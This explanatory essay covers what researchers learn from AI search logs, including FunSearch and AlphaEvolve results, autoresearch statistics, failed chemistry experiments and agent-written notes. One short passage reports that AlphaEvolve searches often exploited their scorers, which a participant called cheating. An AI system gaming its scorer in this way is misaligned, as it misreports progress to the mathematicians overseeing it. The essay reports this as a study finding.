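Mathematicians care less about the largest cap set in any one dimension than about how fast the maximum grows. If c_n is the maximum in n dimensions, the growth rate is

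C = sup c_n^(1/n)

where sup means the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. The vectors containing only 0s and 1s form a cap set of size 2ⁿ, so C is at least 2. The best upper bound when FunSearch appeared was 2.756, and the best lower bound was 2.2180.

To improve the lower bound, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found one with 792 vectors in 12 dimensions, which raised the bound to 2.2184. Sixty percent of their attempts found a set of that size.

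They then read the code and saw that it handled the coordinates, numbered 0 to 11, in four groups of three: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. This suggested that the set might have a symmetry, and a check confirmed that rotating the three entries within any group of a vector in the set gives a vector that is also in the set.

The researchers built this kind of symmetry into the next search. This left far fewer choices, because choosing one vector also brings in its rotated copies. With four groups of three, one choice can add as many as 3⁴ = 81 vectors. FunSearch could now handle 15 and 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. A later update to the journal's page for *New lower bounds for cap sets*, an earlier paper on the problem, records this improvement.

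Davis gives Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and an expert on cap sets, "99.99% of the credit" for the exchange. He also considers it the most interesting part of the project and notes that it depended on readable code. Both points seem right. Someone who knew why the symmetry would be useful could see it in the code, but couldn't have seen it in the weights of a network that produced the same vectors. The symmetry also worked at sizes where nobody had yet found such a set, which is good evidence that the observation didn't just describe one program.

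### Decompiling the hypercube program

Ellenberg later worked on a case in which reading the program led to a theorem. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics and an unusually full account of the search. Geordie Williamson, a team member, also describes the case in his notes for a public lecture, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026).

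The problem concerns arrangements of the numbers 0 to n − 1. An *inversion* is a pair in which the larger number comes first. In the *Bruhat order*, one arrangement lies below another if a series of swaps of two numbers, each increasing the number of inversions, can turn the first into the second. An *interval* consists of all the arrangements between a chosen bottom and a chosen top.

Some intervals have the structure of a d-dimensional hypercube. Their 2^d arrangements correspond to the settings of d independent switches, and turning a switch on moves up the order. The mathematicians wanted to know how large d can be. They had the search maximise the *d-invariant*, which is quick to compute and equals the dimension when the interval is a hypercube. They had found by hand pairs of arrangements with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

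The mathematicians tried FunSearch first, and within half an hour it found programs that did about as well. One run that used only n = 11 reached 17, which equals 2n − 5, but the same program reached only 13 at n = 13. Restarting from that program quickly produced one that reached 21, and the only change that mattered was moving the start of a range of numbers from n/3 to n/4. The mathematicians then tried other starting points themselves and found that always starting at 3 gave 2n − 5 for every n they tested. Williamson recalls that FunSearch found hypercubes of much larger dimension than the team expected, but in the paper this result only matched or fell one short of what they already had.

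AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a general construction and had to do well on average across n from 10 to 50. It beat the known values slightly within hours and by much more overnight. The run evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs and cost about $70 in model calls. Williamson writes that the team then had to "decompile" a program that worked for reasons they didn't understand.

This took several days. The program was long, and much of it did nothing useful. It contained a simulated annealing routine (a standard method of random search) that the mathematicians believe almost never ran. It also searched through many recursive constructions but always chose the same one. The mathematicians noticed that doubling n seemed to change the d-invariant from α to 2α + n and worked out what the active part of the code did when n was a power of 2.

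That part writes each position in binary and reverses the digits. For n = 8, position 1 is 001, which reverses to 100, or 4. Doing this for all eight positions gives the bottom arrangement, 0 4 2 6 1 5 3 7, and reading that backwards gives the top one. The table compares the resulting d-invariants with those of the earlier construction.

| n | Found by hand, 2n − 4 | Digit reversal, (n/2) · log₂ n |
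|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |

The two constructions tie at n = 4 and n = 8, so small cases don't show that digit reversal is better. The mathematicians had already found the same pair of arrangements at n = 8 without noticing the pattern.

The case n = 4 shows why the interval is a hypercube. The bottom arrangement is 0 2 1 3 and the top is 3 1 2 0. Between them lie exactly the arrangements in which each half contains one small number (0 or 1) and one large number (2 or 3). There are 16 of these, and four yes/no questions identify each one:

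- Are the first two numbers in decreasing order?
- Are the last two numbers in decreasing order?
- Does 1 come before 0?
- Does 3 come before 2?

All four answers are "no" at the bottom and "yes" at the top. Every combination of answers fits exactly one arrangement, so this is a four-dimensional hypercube.

For larger powers of 2, Ellenberg and colleagues drew each arrangement as dots on an n × n grid, with position along one side and value along the other. They divided the grid in several ways into rectangles of area n, with sides that are powers of 2. An arrangement belongs to the interval if every such rectangle contains exactly one dot. Each similar rectangle of area 2n then contains two dots, which either rise or fall, so it acts as a switch with two settings. If n = 2^m, there are m · 2^(m−1) of these larger rectangles. Flipping a switch swaps two numbers, changes the number of inversions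 by exactly one and doesn't affect any other switch. They used these facts to prove that the interval is a hypercube of dimension m · 2^(m−1) for every m.

For n = 16, the new hypercube has dimension 32, which is close to the largest possible. A hypercube of dimension d can't contain more arrangements than exist, so 2^d ≤ n!, which gives d ≤ 44.

Parts of the discovery were already known in another field. Dividing the bottom arrangement by n gives a van der Corput sequence, a standard way to spread points evenly over an interval. The arrangements correspond to point sets used for numerical integration, including in finance, and another researcher had already counted them. The new result was that they form an interval in the Bruhat order. The mathematicians searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found no mention of the integration literature, though a few programs mentioned digit reversal. The language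 model could still have learned about these sequences in training.

The logs also showed that the search had found the answer earlier and lost it. Some programs had used digit reversal for powers of 2 but did badly at other sizes, so their average scores were low and the final program didn't descend from them. A digit-reversal program that scored nothing except at powers of 2 would total 32 + 80 = 112 from n = 10 to 50, while the hand-made construction would total 2,276. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest a fairer scorer, which credits a program at each n with its best result at any size up to n, because the true maximum never falls as n grows. The digit-reversal program would total 2,104 under this scorer. Someone reading only the highest-scoring programs could easily miss an idea like digit reversal.

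The team chose to write about a successful search, and they brought a lot of expertise to it. They already suspected that large d-invariants were related to hypercubes, and they recognised a telltale polynomial at n = 8 and n = 16. A reader without that background might have simplified the code correctly and still not known what to prove.

### Handling tens of thousands of programs

AlphaEvolve can run for several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and nobody reads them all. Bäuerle and colleagues used interviews, messages and usage logs to study how 11 mathematicians dealt with this volume over three months and more than 2,300 experiments.

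The mathematicians checked a new experiment several times on the first day, mostly to make sure it was running, and then about once a day or less. They looked first at the graph of the best score, because its shape suggested whether the search was finding new strategies or only improving by tiny amounts that could be rounding errors. Some knew which value would be interesting and could tell when a run would probably never reach it.

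Next they looked at the objects the programs had constructed, especially as pictures, and used these more than the code to judge progress. A language model's short summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. When a result looked promising, some let the search continue to see whether a simpler program would reach the same score. One of them couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy", a problem that gets worse as the number of trials grows.

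The search still often exploited the scorer, even though a separate AI agent checked each set-up for known loopholes. One participant said that when the search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. Participants usually responded by running a short experiment, looking for the exploit, changing the scorer and starting again. This produced dozens of nearly identical experiments whose differences they struggled to remember.

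The study describes working habits and doesn't measure how much anyone learned. The team that built the interface also ran the study, and participants could ask its mathematicians for help, so people working alone may find the process harder. The habit of looking at pictures and top scores, though sensible for monitoring a search, would have missed the low-scoring digit-reversal programs.

### Generalising from small cases

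Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. They also report the failures, which makes the successes easier to judge.

Showing AlphaEvolve less data helped it find programs that work for every n. It was given its own best solutions only for small n, where a pattern is easier to see. The scorer still has to test larger values of n, because two patterns can agree on small cases, as the two hypercube constructions do at 4 and 8.

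Their most complete example concerns *Kakeya sets*. Take a p × p × p grid of points, where p is prime and arithmetic is modulo p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, derived its size:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

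For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, which matches a count of the points in the published construction. The researchers made similar comparisons for several primes. AlphaProof, a third system, then turned Deep Think's argument into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The gain over earlier work was small because the first two terms of the formula were already known.

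The method became less reliable in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which AlphaProof couldn't handle, and gave only an approximate size, which the researchers couldn't compare with exact counts. They had to check the proof by hand. On closer inspection, the construction turned out to be very similar to a published one.

Work on a related problem about *Nikodym sets* shows that people can learn from an imperfect result. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument and obtained a better construction than any known before. Terence Tao, one of the team, wrote a separate paper about it. AlphaEvolve's record was useful because it suggested where to look, though it didn't contain the improved construction.

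A failed search is weak evidence that no better object exists. In a two-dimensional version of the problem, AlphaEvolve missed the best known size until the researchers told it that size was possible. It then found several constructions of that size. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that existing ideas can reach but nobody had taken the time to find, and that it probably isn't the right tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

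### Results that verify but do not explain

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. That is true only for this case, and other methods were already faster in theory for very large matrices.

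A matrix multiplication method found by automated search is a table of coefficients. The table specifies which sums of entries to multiply, as in Strassen's product (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and how to combine the products. Anyone can verify the method by expanding the brackets, but doing so doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough for 4×4 matrices or whether 47 would be.

People can read a program and know exactly how to build an object without knowing why the object is so good. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496, though it succeeded in only 4 of 140 attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction and noticed similarities to a famous cap set in six dimensions. More than two years later, Ellenberg and colleagues wrote that they still had no satisfying account of why the 512-vector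 set is so large, and that there may not be one.

Proofs can also fail to provide understanding. Williamson argues that mathematicians long used proof as a stand-in for understanding because the two usually came together, and that computers have gradually separated them. The proof of the four colour theorem reduced the problem to thousands of cases that a computer checked. A later proof about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes. He expects AI to produce many more proofs without understanding and wants mathematicians to change what they reward.

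A machine-checked proof shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. People still have to check that the statement means what they intended, much as they would check a scorer for loopholes. To learn from the proof, they can adapt the procedure for programs by finding the few lemmas the result mainly depends on, removing assumptions to see which steps fail, and trying the argument on neighbouring problems. If the proof never uses an assumption, the theorem is more general than stated.

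Mathematicians have started doing this kind of work on recent AI results. Williamson cites Sang-il Oum's exposition of OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, and remarks by nine mathematicians on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In October 2026, OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts, some with machine-checked proofs, and it is too early to know what mathematicians will learn from them. If each took as long to understand as the hypercube program, one team would need several years for all of them.

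Zhao and colleagues also want to automate the explanation. They argue that existing evolutionary systems produce only code, although Georgiev and colleagues had already used AI to get from a program to a checked proof. Zhao and colleagues' system, ResearchEVO, first evolves an algorithm without trying to explain it, then searches the literature and writes a paper about why it works. They tested it on error correction for quantum computers and on neural networks that solve physics equations, and report that neither of the resulting papers contained a fabricated citation.

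An explanation can still be wrong even if its citations are real. A system that has to explain whatever the search produces can probably find a plausible theory to cite for almost any algorithm. A stronger test would be to use the explanation to predict which changes to the algorithm will hurt its performance, and by how much, before anyone makes them.

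## Learning from records of experiments, including failures

AlphaEvolve's logs showed that the search had found digit reversal early and then dropped it, which nobody could have learned from the winning program. Experiment logs can also show which changes fail, under what conditions, and which help only in combination.

Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models, has a public record with good examples of learning from experiments. Contributors compete to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in the least time on eight H100 graphics processors. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the original batch size (the amount of text the program processes between weight updates) was half a million tokens, tuned on a 12-layer model. Karpathy's experiments showed that a 26-layer model did better with a million. Comparing the two results shows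 that the best batch size depends on depth, which neither result shows alone, and Karpathy wrote a formula that now sets it for every depth.

A failed trial supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw from it. Karpathy tried many times to replace nanochat's training text, using three other datasets, and never got an improvement. Those failures ruled out only those three datasets, under the settings of the time, but a reader might have decided not to try any others. Another contributor then tried one called ClimbMix, and the README of *nanochat* shows the record training time falling from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

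To learn whether two changes work together, a researcher needs four scores: y₀ with neither change, y_A and y_B with one each, and y_AB with both. The *interaction* is

I = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀

If the baseline scores 50, A alone scores 52, B alone scores 51 and both together score 57, then I = 57 − 52 − 51 + 50 = 4, so the pair adds 4 points more than the sum of the separate effects. Many logs lack one of these scores. For example, a search that keeps A and then adds B never tests B alone.

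### Failed chemical reactions

In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College published the best-known attempt to learn from failed experiments. Alexander Norquist's laboratory there makes crystals that combine metal oxides with organic molecules called amines. He told Haverford College that a paper on five compounds would describe five reactions, although his group might have run a hundred to get them. The rest stayed in notebooks. The team used them as follows:

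1. They built a database of nearly 4,000 reactions from the past decade, many of them failures.
2. They described each reaction by nearly 300 properties.
3. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, to separate successes from failures.
4. They used it to choose conditions for combinations of ingredients that nobody had tried, and ran the reactions.
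5. They fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, to the trained model.

Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that 89% of the model's recommendations produced crystals, compared with 78% of the researchers' own, so the model failed half as often. According to ChemistryViews, the model's success didn't depend on how closely a new amine resembled the known ones. A model that only looked up the most similar old reaction should have done worse on unfamiliar amines.

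The last step produced a tree that people could read. *A Survey of Datasets, Preprocessing, Modeling Mechanisms, and Simulation Tools* calls it a "model of the model" because it restates the support vector machine as if-else rules. The chemists drew three hypotheses from it: reactions with certain amines need vanadium in a particular oxidation state, sodium is important with amines of low polarizability (whose electrons shift little in an electric field), and charge density is critical with especially large amines. Their laboratory experience hadn't led them to expect that polarizability would be important.

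The 89% is evidence for the support vector machine. It doesn't test the three hypotheses or the tree, which could leave out much of what the model does. Each hypothesis needs its own experiment, such as changing the vanadium's oxidation state while keeping everything else the same. The chemists in the comparison came from the laboratory that built the model, so the result may not hold against other experts.

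For simpler reactions, researchers can fit a decision tree directly to the outcomes. *Predicting success in Cu-catalyzed C–N coupling reactions using data science* describes a tree with only three questions, one for each ingredient, that classified 88% of test reactions correctly. The test set was a random quarter of the data, so it may have shared ingredients with the training set.

A model trained only on successful experiments has no information about which conditions fail. The talk abstract *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* reports that leaving out failures made models of the vanadium reactions overconfident. In another study, covered by ChemistryViews, researchers damaged datasets for four common organic reactions in several ways. Adding experimental error did the least harm, while removing negative results had a fundamental effect.

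### Failures that nobody tried

Norquist's notebooks contained failures, but only of reactions that somebody had chosen to run. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured how narrow such choices are in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. Of the 415 amines in published crystal structures of this type, 70 appeared in 79% of the structures. The Haverford records also showed that three students had tried 557 times over three years to make vanadium borates, almost always at pH 8, a value that an earlier publication had used.

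To test whether popular amines worked better, the researchers ran about ten reactions with each of 55 amines, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within sensible limits. At least one reaction gave good crystals for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%), so popularity evidently had little to do with how well an amine worked.

They then trained one model on 467 human-chosen reactions and another on 370 randomly chosen ones, using the same 37 amines, and tested both on 110 new reactions with other amines. The model trained on human choices predicted 69% of the outcomes correctly, and the one trained on random choices predicted 79%. Only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have scored 63%, six percentage points less than the model trained on three years of human-chosen data. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions.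 The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

This test favours the random data somewhat, because the researchers also generated the test reactions at random. It is a fair test if the goal is to explore new conditions, but less so if the goal is to refine a known recipe. In a further round, they ran reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For two amines, both models made such predictions, and the model trained on human-chosen reactions was right more often (16 of 20, against 12 of 20). For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one of the predicted reactions worked for each amine. The model trained on human-chosen reactions was fairly reliable when it predicted success, but it missed many reactions that would have worked.

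Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding the impossible or impractical ones, and sampling from the rest at random. A laboratory could choose one trial in ten this way and the others by its own judgement. Its log would then contain some evidence about conditions that nobody expected to work.

### Seven hundred changes to a training program

Automated researchers produce logs much faster than chemists do. In March 2026, Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a set-up in which an AI coding agent tries to improve a program that trains a language model. In the public version, as described in the guide *Autoresearch*, the agent picks an idea, edits the training code, trains a model for five minutes and checks the *validation loss*, the model's error on text not used in training. The agent records "keep" if the loss fell; otherwise it records "discard" and restores the previous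 code.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy ran an agent for two days, and it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. He used a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model, then moved the changes to a 24-layer one. The time needed to beat GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Twenty successes would be unimpressive if chance could produce about as many. Suppose that none of the 700 changes had any effect and that scores varied randomly along a bell curve. If the agent compared every change with a fixed, accurately measured baseline and kept those at least two standard deviations better, it would keep

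700 × 0.0228 ≈ 16

changes on average. This doesn't show that 16 of Karpathy's 20 were flukes. His rule may have been stricter, and the noise in his short runs may have been small compared with the real effects. It does show that the number of winners, by itself, is no evidence that any of them work.

The expected number also depends on the rule for keeping a change. The public version compares each result with the best so far, so a lucky score makes the next success harder. With no real effects, the second run has a 1/2 chance of being the best yet, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. Over a baseline and 700 trials, the expected number of winners is

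1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

and the final score would be about three standard deviations better than average. A graph of the best score would improve steadily and then level off, just as it would in a successful search. For another of Karpathy's runs on nanochat, Garry's List gives 276 experiments and 29 kept changes, or 10.5% compared with 2.9% for the 700. Without knowing the rule and the noise in each run, nobody can tell which search did better.

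### What the deeper model adds

The result on the 24-layer model is much better evidence than the log. The agent had searched on a 12-layer model, so a change that scored well there by chance had no particular reason to do so again at twice the depth. The researcher was also testing one bundle of changes instead of picking the best ones from 700.

Karpathy repeated the runs, which makes the comparison easier to judge. Nanochat scores models on CORE, an average over 22 evaluations, and GPT-2's score is 0.2565. Before the changes, seven identical runs averaged 0.2571, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven scored below GPT-2. After the changes, five runs averaged 0.2690. If the spread between runs stayed the same, the difference is nearly four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

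Karpathy also trained the later models on less text, lowering the number of tokens per parameter from 9.5 to 8.7 (8% less). If the number of parameters was unchanged, this accounts for most of the 11% saving in training time, and the rest came from processing each token about 3% faster. He could have shortened training further if he had judged the models by CORE alone, but the validation loss, which he considers less noisy, was only slightly better than before (0.71808 against 0.71854). The safest description of the result is that the bundle reached about the same loss in 11% less time.

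It doesn't show which of the 20 changes mattered. A few could account for the whole gain, while others did nothing or did harm. CORE is far too noisy to measure their separate effects. If all 20 contributed equally to the higher score, each added about 0.0006, and detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take roughly 600 runs with the change and 600 without it. Each run costs about $43 at nanochat's estimate of $24 an hour for the hardware. Validation loss would be a better measure for testing the changes separately.

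The order in which a model reads its training data can also affect the result. Karpathy found that shuffling the files could improve scores slightly and that the default order happened to be one of the worse ones. A change that incidentally altered the order could therefore look like a better method.

There is little independent replication. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project called modded-nanogpt, and he reports that the time fell to 1.65 hours. The changes included additions to the model's design as well as tuning, but the same person was working on the same code. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, still lists autoresearch's speed-ups among anecdotes about what agents can contribute to AI research.

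Prime Intellect, an AI company, provides the closest independent comparison. It ran agents on a different contest, in which people compete to train a fixed model efficiently on fixed data, and released about 10,000 run logs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to develop new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. The coding agent Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings, so thousands of runs may cover only a handful of ideas. Someone reading such a log should count the distinct ideas before concluding that the search was thorough.

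### Order and missing reasons

In a search like autoresearch, each trial's result depends on which changes the agent kept earlier. Suppose trial 40 raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and failed because training became unstable. Trial 300 then made training more stable. The higher rate might now help, but the log still marks it as a failure. A "discard" means only that a change did not help when added to a particular version of the program, so the log should identify that version.

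Conversely, a kept change that was useful at trial 50 may do nothing after trial 400 introduces a better solution to the same problem. The agent has no reason to remove it, so it stays in the final program.

Logs also tend to omit reasons. An entry such as "try depth=10" records an action and a score, but not what the agent expected or why. If the agent expected depth to help because the model was too small, a failure is evidence against that explanation, but readers learn much less if the agent picked the number at random. Prime Intellect released its agents' scratchpads along with the logs, which should help readers recover some of the missing reasons. Agents may still write reasons that had little effect on what they did, so a prediction recorded before the run is more useful than an explanation written afterwards.

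Fuller records can help others repeat the work. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), researchers gave AI agents either conventional papers or packages of research material prepared for agents, and asked them to reproduce the results. On hard tasks, the agents succeeded 54.5% of the time with the packages and 46.0% with the papers. Some of the biggest gains came on complicated training procedures whose settings interacted in ways the papers only outlined. The packages differ from papers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of recording reasons or failures.

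### When the log calls a failure a success

All of these methods rely on correct outcome labels in the log. There was a dispute over whether the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, labeled its outcomes correctly. Its robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the products from their *X-ray diffraction* patterns, which form when X-rays scatter off a crystal. In November 2023, its team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as novel.

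Chemists including Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms share positions at random. The A-Lab team's calculations had predicted ordered versions, with each metal in its own positions. The two versions can produce very similar diffraction patterns, so software looking for the ordered version may wrongly identify it in a disordered sample. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

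If the critics are right, about 27 of the 58 outcomes have the wrong label. A model trained on that log would learn to make known, disordered compounds but label them as new, ordered ones. Repeating the reactions wouldn't reveal the error, because the software would misread the same pattern again. A laboratory can guard against this by keeping the raw measurements and having specialists relabel a random sample with a different method. It should also keep "the product matches the target" and "the product is new" as separate labels, because the first requires a measurement and the second requires a search of earlier work.

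### Testing what a log seems to show

Rerunning the apparent winners removes most of those that only won by chance. Suppose that 20 of the 700 changes help and that a two-standard-deviation test catches 80% of them. Then 16 useful changes pass the test, but about 15 of the 680 useless ones also pass, so nearly half of the apparent winners are false. Rerunning those 31 with new random seeds, against a newly measured baseline, leaves about 13 useful changes and, on average, fewer than one useless one. This adds only 31 runs to the original 700, plus a few for the baseline.

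The gains in a log are also too large on average, because the search selects changes whose luck was good. If real effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of an effect is

estimate = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a measured gain of 3 shrinks to 3 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6. Researchers can estimate σ by running the unchanged program several times. Estimating τ is harder, but subtracting σ² from the variance of all measured gains, including those from discarded trials, gives a rough value for τ². The need for this estimate is one practical reason to log failures even when each one seems uninteresting.

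The next step is *ablation*, the same one-at-a-time removal that helps readers simplify evolved programs. It can mislead when two changes solve the same problem, because removing either one alone has no effect and a researcher might delete both. Testing all combinations of 20 changes would take 2²⁰ runs, or just over a million, but a standard screening design needs 24. Each change is on in 12 runs and off in the other 12, balanced so that no change regularly coincides with another. Every comparison uses all 24 runs and has a standard error of 0.41σ, compared with 1.41σ for a single run with the change and one without. Strong interactions between changes can distort the estimates, so the most important pairs still need the four-way test.

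Finally, the researcher needs test data that the search has never used. Checking 700 changes against the same validation text favours changes that suit that text, even if the model never trains on it. Each round of checking and adjusting makes the held-out data a little less independent, and people easily lose count of the rounds. *Tacet* (2026) proposes a programming language that does statistical accounting automatically.

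Edan Toledo and colleagues measured this problem in 2025 on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from machine-learning competitions. Their agents wrote many candidate solutions and submitted one chosen by its validation score. If they had instead submitted the candidate with the best score on the hidden test data, the share of attempts that won medals would have been about 9 to 13 percentage points higher. No agent could achieve all of that gain, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck too. But the gap shows that the logs often contained a better solution than the one submitted.

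## Turning agents' work logs into notes that other agents can use

An AI agent's log is a transcript of everything the agent wrote, ran and saw. People rarely read the full log, so what the agent worked out usually stays there. The next agent starts without that knowledge and may spend hours rediscovering it. Researchers have therefore tried having a language model read old transcripts and write notes to include in later agents' prompts.

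ExpeL (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It collected an agent's successful and failed attempts at a set of tasks, and a language model drew general insights from them for use on later tasks. The model could also edit earlier insights and vote them up or down as new attempts came in. ReasoningBank, which followed in 2025, distils strategies from both successes and failures and retrieves them on later tasks, according to *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Neither system changes the model's weights, so any benefit must come from what the agent reads.

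### From transcript to note

The details vary between systems, but a full pipeline has six steps:

1. Split the transcript into episodes. An episode is a stretch of work with one aim and an outcome that somebody can check, such as an attempt to fix one failing test.
2. Judge each outcome, with a test or a scorer if possible. The agent's own statement that a fix worked is weak evidence, and a wrong label at this step turns a mistake into advice.
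3. Extract the lesson together with its conditions. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, use a format with five parts: the observed result, the proposed explanation, the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and links to the supporting records. A later agent can then keep the observation even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.
4. Store it. Evolver, a system by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evolver*, marks automatically drafted notes as unproven and holds them in quarantine until a review approves them.
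5. Retrieve it for a new task. The system compares the task's description with each note's conditions and adds the best matches to the prompt.
6. Revise or delete it. If a later agent follows the note and fails, someone has to narrow the conditions or withdraw the note. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe an agent that can withdraw its own tools and rules in the middle of a run without losing the rest of its work.

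Zhou and colleagues' system checks a revised note's references and format before publishing it, but doesn't require evidence that the revision improves later work.

### A useful lesson and a harmful one

Suppose that an agent has to predict the height of high water in one harbour from 30 years of gauge readings. It tests each version of its program on a separate year of readings that somebody has checked by hand. The log, which is invented, reads as follows:

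| Step | What the agent did | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted a simple tide formula | 92 cm |
| 2 | Added more terms to the formula | 91 cm |
| 3 | Found that the first three years were in feet and converted them to metres | 25 cm |
| 4 | Noticed that the gauge records 9.99 m when it fails, and deleted all readings above 6 m | 12 cm |

A language model might extract this lesson from step 3: "If a gauge file covers many years, look for a sudden change in the average level before making the formula more complicated. In one file, three years were in feet, and converting them cut the error from 91 cm to 25 cm. This check has not been tested on other gauges." An agent working on another harbour can use this note, and will lose only a minute if its file has no such jump.

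From step 4, the model might extract the note "Before fitting a tide formula, delete readings above 6 m. This halves the error." The note accurately describes what happened, and the deletion was safe in this harbour, where no real tide comes near 6 m. But in a port where high water often reaches 8 m, an agent that followed the note would delete the tides it was supposed to predict. A safer note would be "This type of gauge records 9.99 m when it fails. Remove those readings."

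Retrieval wouldn't filter out the harmful note, because it matches the second agent's task as well as the useful note does. Both notes concern tide gauges and came from successful steps. The harmful note leaves out why the deletion worked, although the transcript included the reason.

### The form of a lesson

The same experience can reach the next agent in several forms.

| Form | In the tide example | Advantage | Main risk |
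|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The whole transcript | Nothing is missing | It is long, and the relevant line is hard to find |
| Written rule | The note about changes in the average level | People can read and correct it | The conditions may drop out |
| Executable skill | A script that finds jumps and converts the units | It does the same thing every time | It may assume a file layout or software that the new task lacks |
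| Compact control instruction | A few keywords, two steps and a warning about 9.99 | It uses little of the prompt | There is little room for reasons |

The length of the notes matters because an agent calls its model many times, and each call usually includes the notes again. Over 100 calls, a 2,500-token document adds 250,000 input tokens, while a 230-token note adds 23,000.

Wang, Ren and Zhang (2026) compared roughly those lengths in *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes*. Their compact form, which they call a *gene*, contains keywords, a one-line summary and a few steps, including things to avoid. The longer form is a skill document with an overview, a workflow, common pitfalls, examples and scripts. For each of 45 scientific programming tasks, they prepared both forms from the same experience. In one task, the program has to find peaks in a light spectrum. The gene for that task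 includes a step that agents often miss, which is to convert the minimum distance between peaks from wavelengths into numbers of samples. The table shows the average share of checks that the programs passed.

| Notes in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Skill document | 50.7 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| The gene's keywords only | 57.9 | 49.1 | 53.5 |
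| Gene | 59.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Gene rewritten as prose | 56.8 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Two complementary genes | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

Every form of note helped the weaker model but not the stronger one. The gene's main advantage over the skill document is that it barely reduced the stronger model's performance.

I wouldn't put much weight on small differences in this table. The condition without notes averaged 51.0% here and 49.8% in another experiment from the same study, so scores vary by about a point for no obvious reason. Some of the other results are odd. Two genes that contradicted each other scored 53.2%, far better than two that were meant to complement each other, and a gene deliberately made too restrictive scored 55.9%, better than the original. A gene containing only warnings from past failures scored 54.4%, compared with 52.3% for one containing only a strategy, and combining them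 did worse than either. One of the researchers works at EvoMap, which runs a network for sharing genes between agents.

An agent can also use both short notes and the raw history. In LabBook, the agent rewrites one notebook after every trial, recording the idea behind each approach, the details that mattered and the lesson. A separate log keeps every program and its full result. Before writing its next program, the agent can make up to five lookups in the log, so it can get the exact code of an earlier trial without having every program in its prompt.

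### Notes within a single search

LabBook's notes help the same agent on the same problem, which is the easiest case. Yuan and colleagues tested LabBook on 49 programming problems scored from 0 to 100. By the end of the budget, it was 6.1 points ahead of the best of three evolutionary systems with one model and 6.9 points ahead with another. With the first model, it passed the final score of AdaEvolve, one of those systems, for $0.24 per problem instead of $0.35. LabBook differs from these systems in much more than its notebook, so the comparison can't show how much the notes contributed.

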